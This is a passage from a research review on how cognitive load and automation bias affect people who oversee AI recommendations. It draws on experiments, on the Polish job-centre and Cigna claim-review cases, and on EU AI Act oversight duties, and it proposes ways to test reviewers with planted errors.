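A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, had the opposite result. Looking for assumptions roughly halved the odds of judging the output accurately, compared with no exercise (odds ratio 0.45, p = 0.002). This analysis also suggests that people were more accurate on the drafts that contained errors, although the raw figures show the opposite. The outcome may have been coded backwards, in which case the adjusted result would favour the exercise. Until someone settles this, the experiment is poor evidence for either conclusion.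 Dropouts are another concern, because the researchers assigned people to the groups in rotation, but only 45 finished in the assumptions group, compared with 60 in the group with no exercise.

Average workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.39), though such ratings can miss real load. Ghosh and colleagues did not vary workload.

### Changing when the advice appears

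In the most studied forcing design, people give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and results on it conflict. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), 298 people predicted whether 15 university students would graduate or drop out. The AI was right about 11 of them. Some participants saw its prediction immediately, while others had to commit to their own first.

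Giving an answer before seeing the AI's raised the odds that people ended up with the AI's wrong answer by about 60% (p = 0.001). Overall agreement with the AI also rose slightly, though not quite significantly (p = 0.06), so people may simply have become more accepting of its advice. Those who answered first also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes for the whole study instead of 13.8. Spillner and colleagues think people who had already worked on a case may have been more open to the AI's suggestion. They propose asking for a first answer only in low-confidence cases. All participants saw the same four wrong predictions, so the result may depend partly on the particular students those predictions were about.

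*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people could request advice, and did so for about a quarter of the pairs. Their overall accuracy was about the same as when the advice was always shown. They followed advice more readily when they had asked for it, but they missed correct advice they hadn't requested.

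In the last experiment, 86 people saw the AI's advice immediately for some pairs. For other pairs, they answered first and saw the advice only if it disagreed with their answer. The table compares their final answers with the AI's, including for pairs where they saw no advice.

| When advice appeared | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.94 | 0.28 | 2.13 | −0.49 |
| Only after a disagreement | 0.96 | 0.38 | 2.03 | −0.70 |

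Discrimination hardly changed, and people ended up agreeing with the AI more often whether it was right or wrong. The rise in F came from mistakes that people shared with the AI. On about a quarter of the pairs the AI got wrong, people made the same mistake in their first answer, so no advice appeared to prompt a second look. When advice did appear, people used it fairly well, switching to it about 59% of the time when it was right and 16% when it was wrong.

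Neither study added load. The best evidence on the order of advice under time pressure comes from Swaroop and colleagues' alien puzzles. People who answered first overrelied less than people who saw the advice with the puzzle, but they were slower. Over 20 minutes, that works out to roughly 17 points for those who answered first, compared with 22 for the others. Answering first may therefore reduce overreliance in hurried people, but it would noticeably slow someone with a queue of cases.

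### Letting a rule combine separate judgments

An organisation could stop asking people to weigh AI advice if they do it badly. Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. Otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

The researchers tested this rule on their ten datasets by pairing decisions people had made without AI. The rule was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people advice (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27), with gains of 0.2 to 6.6 points in individual datasets. Against advice with explanations, it did better in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three came from a study of fake hotel reviews, in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

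Tie-breakers aren't much better than people who receive advice directly at telling when the AI is right. In disagreements, tie-breakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.48, compared with about 0.4 for people advised directly. The main difference is that tie-breakers sided with the AI far more often than advised people, who tended to stick to their own answers.

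The rule's benefit therefore depends on the AI's accuracy. The rule was 10.4 points more accurate than advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those averages, it improves accuracy overall only if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of cases across the datasets.

The rule also depends on people being accurate by themselves, which is where load would matter. If both people are right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the rule's accuracy is

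pa + p²(1 − a) + p(1 − p)a

The terms cover cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the first person is right, and where only the AI is right. With an AI that is right 80% of the time:

| Each person's accuracy | Accuracy of the rule | Cases needing a second person |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | 32% |
| 70% | 83% | 38% |
| 60% | 74% | 44% |

Berger and colleagues did not test the rule under added load, but if load cut both people's accuracy from 80% to 60%, the rule would go from beating the AI alone to doing worse than it. More cases would also need a second person, when people had the least time to spare. In the real datasets, 22% to 49% of cases needed one. Giving disagreements to an expert would help, because the rule did worse than ordinary advice when the tie-breaker was a low performer. The rule also does not catch mistakes that the first person and the AI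 share, and neither does the face-matching design that showed advice only after a disagreement.

### Paying people to check

A company could instead make checking worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, begin with a model of a person who either accepts the AI's answer or works out her own. She accepts when

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right, γ is the reward for a correct answer, β is the penalty for a wrong one, and λ is the cost of her effort. If a correct answer earns 6p, a wrong one costs nothing and working out an answer costs her the equivalent of 1p, she should accept even when the AI is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than she is. If a ringing phone doubles the cost of her effort, that margin doubles too.

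A bonus for working out the correct answer can close the gap. In the model, the bonus should be λ/P_H, or 1.25p if she is right 80% of the time. On the busy day it should be 2.5p, so a bonus set on quiet days would be too small on busy days, when she needs it most.

In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted images. They could accept the AI's answer or solve the image themselves, which took longer. One group earned 6p per correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the image. A third earned 3p, plus 6p for solving an image on which the AI had low confidence.

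| Payment | Accepted without solving | Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | Accuracy | Images finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 51% | 17% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every image | 13% | 45% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus when AI confidence was low | 20% | 32% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced immediate acceptance, but in much of the extra solving, people still gave the AI's answer. Some will have reached it honestly, while others said they chose to solve images just to collect the bonus. The targeted bonus lowered immediate acceptance from 22% to 13% where people tended to beat the AI, but also from 73% to 52% where the AI tended to beat people, so it also discouraged some good acceptances.

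Holstein and colleagues report that the targeted bonus significantly improved accuracy, but the evidence is much weaker than their statistics suggest. The gain was one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance and would normally give a t-value of about 0.5, but they report 5.04. They gave more weight to people who finished more images, and their analysis may have treated those weights as extra participants. The fall in immediate acceptance was large enough to remain convincing despite this problem.

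The targeted bonus also raised reported workload and slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by images finished gives about 15.4 correct answers in five minutes with the bonus, compared with 16.3 without one. All three groups faced the same countdown and nobody had a second task, so the experiment shows that payment can change what hurried people do, but not whether it works better or worse when people are hurried.

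### Training people in advance

Forcing, second opinions and bonuses all add work at the moment of decision, but people can do training before the busy period starts. Alami found that real-time training built on the AI's explanations could be as effective as traditional guided training at improving performance and matching trust to the system's reliability.

A fall in blind reliance is encouraging, but trained people may have either become better at telling good advice from bad or just learned to distrust the system. Alami reports the effects of training and workload separately, so these findings don't show whether trained operators keep checking alerts when their workload rises. Even an operator who knows how to verify an alert has to look away from her other tasks to do it. Training would help her most if it made each check quicker or taught her which alerts she could safely leave unchecked.

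### When attention is already short

Forcing depends on people having spare attention. An interruption may be enough to start the insurance reviewer thinking if she skips checks because they are tedious, but it adds another demand if she skips them because she is on the phone. Suppose she has 60 seconds for a claim and needs 45 to find the relevant page. A 30-second wait does no harm if she spends it reading the file, as she is meant to. If she spends it on the phone, she has only 30 seconds left and can't finish the check.

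When people under load are asked for their own answer before seeing the AI's, they can simply guess, which gives them little to compare with the AI's answer. If the guess matches a wrong recommendation, they may become more confident in the mistake. Prompts are just as easy to answer without much thought. Ghosh and colleagues' exercises had no right or wrong answers, and people could move on from the assumptions exercise after responding about a single step.

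Forcing could still work on busy people who have some choice about where to direct their attention, as the drone operators seemed to. But any attention they return to the AI's alerts may come from their other tasks. Alami proposes systems that adapt to workload and task priority. Such a system could force a check only when the operator had time for it, but she would then get no such help when she was busiest. Adaptive support like the kind Buçinca's team trained on earlier decisions might also raise accuracy without demanding more thought, but the team did not test it under added load either.

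### Fewer cases, or better-chosen ones

Reducing reviewers' workload seems the most direct remedy, but it needs testing as much as the others do. A company could randomly assign reviewers to lighter or heavier caseloads made up of the same kinds of claims. The remedy would succeed only if reviewers with lighter caseloads accepted a smaller share of wrong recommendations without accepting a much smaller share of correct ones. The company would also have to count errors in the claims it moved to other reviewers or left waiting.

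Spare time alone may not be enough to help people judge AI advice. A thesis by Zelun Tony Zhang concludes that people are especially prone to relying too much on an AI after repeated interactions with it. A benefit found in an hour-long trial could therefore fade within weeks.

Selective review would keep the reviewer's total time the same but spend it on fewer claims. Suppose that she looks briefly at 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and catches 40 of the mistakes. If she instead examined only 300 claims that the system had flagged as doubtful, she might catch 80% of the mistakes among them. Selective review catches more mistakes overall if

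s × r₁ > r₀

where s is the share of all mistakes that fall among the flagged claims, r₁ is the share of those that she catches, and r₀ is the share she catches when she reviews everything. Here s has to exceed one half. If the flagged claims contained 70 of the mistakes, she would catch 56. If they contained only 45, she would catch 36, fewer than before, and nobody would look at the other 55.

The AI's own confidence is the easiest flag to obtain, and Holstein and colleagues used it to target their bonus, but it misses mistakes that the AI makes confidently. Disagreement between the person and the AI can be a better flag. In Kokje and colleagues' last experiment, people initially disagreed with the AI on about 15% of the face pairs, and those pairs contained about three-quarters of its mistakes. But people had to judge every pair themselves to reveal the disagreements, so this method saves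 no time. An AI that abstains on some cases also needs a reliable way to choose them, which the finance experiment did not test because it picked them at random. A trial of selective review would have to follow up a random sample of the unflagged claims, because reviewers would no longer see the mistakes that the flag missed.

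## What does this mean for human oversight of AI decisions?

The insurance company employs a reviewer to catch the AI's mistakes before they reach a customer. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat catching errors as the core of this job and analyse it with signal detection theory, but their signal is a wrong output. The reviewer's hit rate is then the share of wrong recommendations she catches (1 − F), and her false-alarm rate is the share of correct ones she overturns (1 − H). Her d′ stays the same and c only changes sign, since someone who leans towards accepting advice also leans away from reporting errors.

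Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones. Unfairness is harder to detect because someone must first choose a standard of fairness. A reviewer who sees one claim at a time may never notice that the AI refuses claims from one group of customers more often than from another.

### How a better AI can hide worse oversight

Suppose every claim is either paid in full or refused. Overriding a wrong recommendation then always fixes a mistake, and overriding a correct one always creates a mistake. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, the share of correct final decisions is

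aH + (1 − a)(1 − F)

A hypothetical reviewer with time to think accepts 90% of the AI's correct recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. Under cognitive load, the same reviewer accepts 95% of the correct ones and 75% of the wrong ones. The table applies these rates to 2,000 claims.

| AI accuracy | Reviewer | AI errors caught | Correct advice overturned | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | At leisure | 240 of 400 | 160 of 1,600 | 84% |
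| 80% | Under load | 100 of 400 | 80 of 1,600 | 81% |
| 95% | At leisure | 60 of 100 | 190 of 1,900 | 88.5% |
| 95% | Under load | 25 of 100 | 95 of 1,900 | 91.5% |

Load lowers final accuracy by three points with the weaker AI and raises it by three points with the better one. With either AI, she catches 25% of its errors under load, down from 60%.

Under cognitive load, the reviewer accepts five more of every 100 correct recommendations and 35 more of every 100 wrong ones. The gains and losses cancel out when the AI is 87.5% accurate, making seven correct recommendations for each wrong one. If the AI is more accurate than that, a manager who tracks only average accuracy will conclude that the reviewer does better under load.

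The manager might be right if all mistakes do equal harm. But a missed AI error could be worse than a mistaken override, for example if the AI repeats the same error across thousands of claims while the reviewer's mistakes are scattered. With the 95% AI, the unhurried reviewer does less harm overall if a missed error is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as a mistaken override.

Judged by average accuracy, the company also may not need her. The better AI would be right 95% of the time by itself, which is higher than her final accuracy at either pace. When she has ample time, she improves on the AI alone only if its accuracy is below about 86%. When she is under load, its accuracy must be below about 83%.

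These calculations hold only if her acceptance rates don't depend on how good the AI is, which is unlikely. A person has good reason to accept advice more readily when one piece in twenty is wrong than when one in five is. A better AI's remaining errors may also be harder to spot.

### When the AI gets worse

The company may not notice that its reviewer has stopped catching errors until the AI gets worse. When the AI is 95% accurate, final accuracy is higher if she is under load (91.5%) than if she is at leisure (88.5%). If a faulty update cuts the AI's accuracy to 60% and her acceptance rates stay the same, final accuracy falls to 67% under load but only to 78% at leisure.

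*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people cope with a failing AI. In the experiment, 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally none.

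The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's answer, a form of cognitive forcing that didn't help overall. Their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly, so the recordings had not simply become harder. Yet these physicians became less confident in their first answers as the AI got worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves rather than the AI.

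Only six of the 48 mentioned the AI's decline without prompting. When the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed, 18 reported it. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the image of a different recording. This mismatch should have been another warning sign, but it also makes the physicians' performance in that block harder to interpret.

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. People using the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. When the AI was good, the physicians failed the first standard, scoring 81% against its 90%. Once the AI had deteriorated, they met the first standard but failed the second, because they did worse with the AI than they did unaided. They had no second task or deadline and could replay each recording as often as they liked. A busy overseer might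 well do worse, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Supervising AI at work

Overseeing AI can itself add to cognitive load. Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, surveyed 1,488 full-time US workers about their use of AI. Workers whose jobs involved a lot of AI oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than those whose jobs involved little, according to ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI*. One consultant told CBS News, in *Is AI productivity prompting burnout?*, that he keeps several windows open because one AI task may take five seconds and another five minutes. Supervising several AI tools this way is, in effect, doing several tasks at once.

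The researchers call the resulting exhaustion "brain fry", and 14% of the AI users said they had experienced it. But Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) shows that the question covered fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI, so some users might have answered yes because of fatigue unrelated to oversight.

The survey can't show that oversight caused the fatigue, because people who supervise AI may have more demanding jobs in other ways. Press accounts also disagree about its findings on mistakes. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports 39% more major errors among people with brain fry, while ITPro applies the 39% figure to their wish to quit. The Decoder also notes that all the answers are self-reported and that BCG sells advice on introducing AI. Nobody checked the workers' decisions, so the survey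 can't show whether tired overseers miss more AI errors.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) describes a setting where the number of alerts could easily overwhelm an overseer. A submarine technician who runs the combat systems would also monitor cybersecurity alerts from nearly a thousand networked devices. Some alerts signal an attack, while others concern outdated printer software or faults that the crew can't fix at sea. The paper cites a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, which found that security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, 83% of them false. One person on watch around the clock would have about 19 seconds for each alert.

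They propose estimating the technician's workload from data the submarine already records, such as depth, recent manoeuvres and the number of nearby vessels. The system would hold back low-value alerts when the technician was busy. It would lower its threshold for showing alerts when outside connections made an attack more likely. When both conditions held, it would weigh the importance of each alert.

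This design has no test results, and Conklin and colleagues present the link between the submarine's situation and the quality of human review as a hypothesis. They also recognise that hiding alerts from busy operators could teach the operators to approve the rest without thinking, so their design records every hidden alert for later audit and regularly sends people a sample to review.

### Polish job centres and Cigna's claim reviews

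From 2014, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks had the final say, but early statistics showed they overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. They rarely did so mainly because they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but also because they feared trouble with supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision.

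A low override rate limits how many errors the clerks could have caught. If the system had put 5% of people in the wrong group, clerks who overrode 1% of its results could have corrected at most a fifth of those errors. We can't calculate the actual share because nobody had an independent record of each person's correct group. A low override rate doesn't by itself prove that oversight failed, since an excellent system would need few overrides.

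Poland's Supreme Audit Office found a different kind of error. The scoring rules treated women differently from men, and single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to end up in the group that received the least help. A clerk with more time might have corrected individual cases without seeing this pattern. The Ministry of Labour wanted clerks to keep the final say, but it also wanted more standardised decisions, which gave clerks less reason to overrule the system. In 2018 the Constitutional Court ruled against the system because the government, rather than parliament, had decided what personal data it would use. The government then moved to abolish the scoring, which ended in 2019.

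Cigna, a US health insurer, used a system called PXDX to review claims. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found from internal spreadsheets that Cigna's doctors refused payment for 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors may have spent longer on a few claims, but at that average they couldn't have opened most patients' files. The short review time is stronger evidence that the doctors weren't checking claims than a low override rate would be, though it doesn't show how many refusals were wrong.

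Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that the company had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings. A former official who helped conceive the program said that the team thought it might fall into a legal grey zone, but that the company's lawyers approved it.

Cathy McMorris Rodgers, a member of Congress, later wrote to Cigna with concerns that policyholders were paying for care their insurance should cover. She cited figures from a different process, in which approval is requested before treatment and about 80% of the denials in question were overturned. Two Cigna members also sued in California, alleging that the company had failed to review claims thoroughly and fairly. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable".

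Neither organisation measured its reviewers' cognitive load. In Poland, staff rarely overrode the system mainly because they lacked time, which fits the experiments on time pressure. But the Cigna case shows that if a company designs a process so that doctors can reject claims without opening files, the doctors may skip verification even when they aren't busy.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) summarises the article's main requirements. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.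 The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

Overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and interpret its outputs correctly
- remain aware of their own tendency towards automation bias
- decide not to use an output, or override it
- intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely.

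Article 26(2) also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, interprets this as requiring, for each high-risk system, qualified staff with the power and technical means to adapt it or switch it off.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review.

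Articles 14 and 26 set no maximum caseload, minimum time per case or minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* also criticises current legislation for not defining what adequate supervision involves or what skills overseers need. A deployer could therefore train the insurance reviewer, give her a stop button and assign her more claims than she has time to read. Her lawyer might argue that "necessary support" includes enough time, but Article 26 doesn't specify this.

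### Is awareness enough?

Knowing about automation bias could make the reviewer stricter and might persuade her to use spare time for checking, but it can't give her more time. Suppose a proper check takes three minutes and she has to decide 400 claims in an eight-hour day. She can check at most 160 of them, or 40%. If she catches 60% of the errors in the claims she checks and follows the AI on the rest, she catches 24% of all errors. That is almost exactly how the invented reviewer performed under load, even though this reviewer is fully aware of automation bias and judges every claim she checks as well as before.

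Unless she can spot the doubtful claims at a glance, the company would have to cut her caseload to 160 to get her back to 60%. Even that might not be enough, since some medical students in the prescribing experiment seem not to have used their spare attention to check.

Better self-knowledge doesn't reliably protect people from wrong advice either. In a 2023 logical-reasoning experiment, Gaole He and colleagues gave some participants a tutorial to help them judge their own performance. Among people who had misjudged it, the average error in their self-assessment fell from 1.67 to 1.14. But Liu (2026) reanalysed the data in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* and found that the tutorial did not make people more accurate when the AI was wrong. The estimated effect was −0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.089 to 0.060, so a modest benefit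 is possible but a large one is unlikely. The tutorial was about people's own performance rather than automation bias, so this is indirect evidence on the kind of awareness Article 14 requires.

People can also miss an AI's errors when they have the evidence to spot them. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) had 1,339 Greek teachers each review a grade of 5 out of 10 that was deliberately wrong. The teachers could work out the fair grade from a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers the fair grade was 8, so the given grade was too harsh, and for others it was 2, so the given grade was too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had.

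When the grade was too harsh, teachers' own grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. The researchers report a 22% larger gap for the AI, based on a regression estimate of 0.30 points, but the raw averages differ by about 14%. When the grade was too lenient, the supposed source made no significant difference.

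Either way, teachers left roughly half of the original three-point error in the harsh grades. Most of the problem was therefore that teachers were reluctant to move far from a given grade, whoever gave it, and a warning only about AI might not address that. Each teacher graded only one exercise, and the incentive was only a €0.50 donation to charity, so some may not have read the list carefully.

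### Should anyone rely on human oversight?

Ben Green argued in a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, that governments should not treat human oversight as a solution to the risks of algorithms, because people are largely unable to do what these policies expect of them. Requiring oversight gives a false sense of security, makes it easier to justify using faulty systems, and shifts blame from the agencies and companies that chose them to frontline staff. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, with public review before the agency goes ahead.

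Others have reached similar conclusions about parts of this argument. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that oversight can give a false sense of security if people fail systematically, and notes that nobody yet knows how reliable overseers are in general. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) warned in 2025 that an organisation should not use a human in the process to deflect accountability for a system's decisions. Blaming overseers can be especially unfair when they lack the information, power or attention to do their job. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes how overseers may rubber-stamp decisions, or feel useless beside a highly accurate system, and still bear responsibility for outcomes they couldn't influence.

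One reason to keep a reviewer is that they can catch some of the AI's errors. With the 95% accurate AI, removing the hypothetical reviewer would raise final accuracy, but all 100 errors in 2,000 claims would go through instead of 75 or 40. If the AI then deteriorated, nobody could overrule it. The physicians in Schlicker's study rarely noticed that their AI was failing, but still reached the right answer 58% of the time in the block where it was always wrong. Some of the errors they avoided could have been serious for real patients.

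A reviewer can therefore be a useful but unreliable safeguard, and Green's argument is stronger against assuming that oversight works than against having it. This unreliability is also a reason to make different people responsible for catching different errors. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a physician under time pressure to detect a malfunction across many patients, because they can monitor overall trends. In Poland, too, the audit office identified the pattern of unfair scoring, rather than the clerks. A physician or clerk can still catch errors that take knowledge of the individual case to notice.

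### Testing overseers with known errors

An organisation can check compliance with Article 14 using a list of questions, such as whether the overseer has been told about automation bias and whether there is a stop button. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that checklists are cheap but may lead auditors to assume that oversight works. An organisation can instead test whether overseers detect errors and override them correctly, but this takes expertise and money, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. The researchers suggest combining the two methods, for instance by running a test when a checklist gives no clear answer.

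To run a test, the insurance company could add claims with known answers to the reviewer's normal queue, some with wrong recommendations. It could then analyse the results with Liu's "stress test", which compares how often people are right before and after they see wrong advice. Liu applied it to existing experiments, three of which give the following averages.

| Task | People | Right before wrong advice | Right after wrong advice |
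|---|---|---|---|
| Judging art | 244 | 51% | 34% |
| Dermatology | 223 | 51% | 44% |
| Planning trips | 258 | 47% | 46% |

In Salimzadeh's trip-planning experiment, people's accuracy after wrong advice differed greatly between the simpler and more complex trips, but so did their accuracy before the advice. Once Liu adjusted for the earlier answers, the effect of complexity was no longer significant (p = 0.119). This weakens the case that complexity made people more vulnerable to wrong advice, although each person received only one wrong recommendation, so the analysis may not have detected a real effect.

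A test must also include correct recommendations, because people in the art experiment who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42).

Liu also used a chess experiment to track what happens when an AI suddenly gets worse. The AI's advice went from 80% correct to 20% correct after 20 moves. The share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21% over the next five moves, then rose to 33% over the five after that. People's first choices, made without advice, did not decline similarly. The company could simulate this with its reviewers to find out how long they take to respond to a failing system.

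None of the five experiments Liu reanalysed involved workplace overseers or varied participants' workload. To learn how workload affects oversight, the company would have to test the same reviewers on quiet and busy days with equally difficult claims. It would also need many planted errors, because if a reviewer catches six out of ten, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Reliably distinguishing a catch rate of 60% from one of 25% takes about 30 planted errors in each condition. At a realistic rate of one error in twenty recommendations, that means about 600 test claims on quiet days and 600 on busy ones.

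Planting errors more often would shorten the test but might make reviewers unusually alert. Reviewers might also behave differently if they knew the test days. Errors that are too obvious would overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes, so the planted errors should resemble mistakes the AI has made. The test should include both wrongful refusals and wrongful payments because, given Goulas and colleagues' results, reviewers may correct one kind less readily than the other. The company would have to keep the test claims separate from real payments and count the time spent reviewing them as part of the reviewers' caseload.
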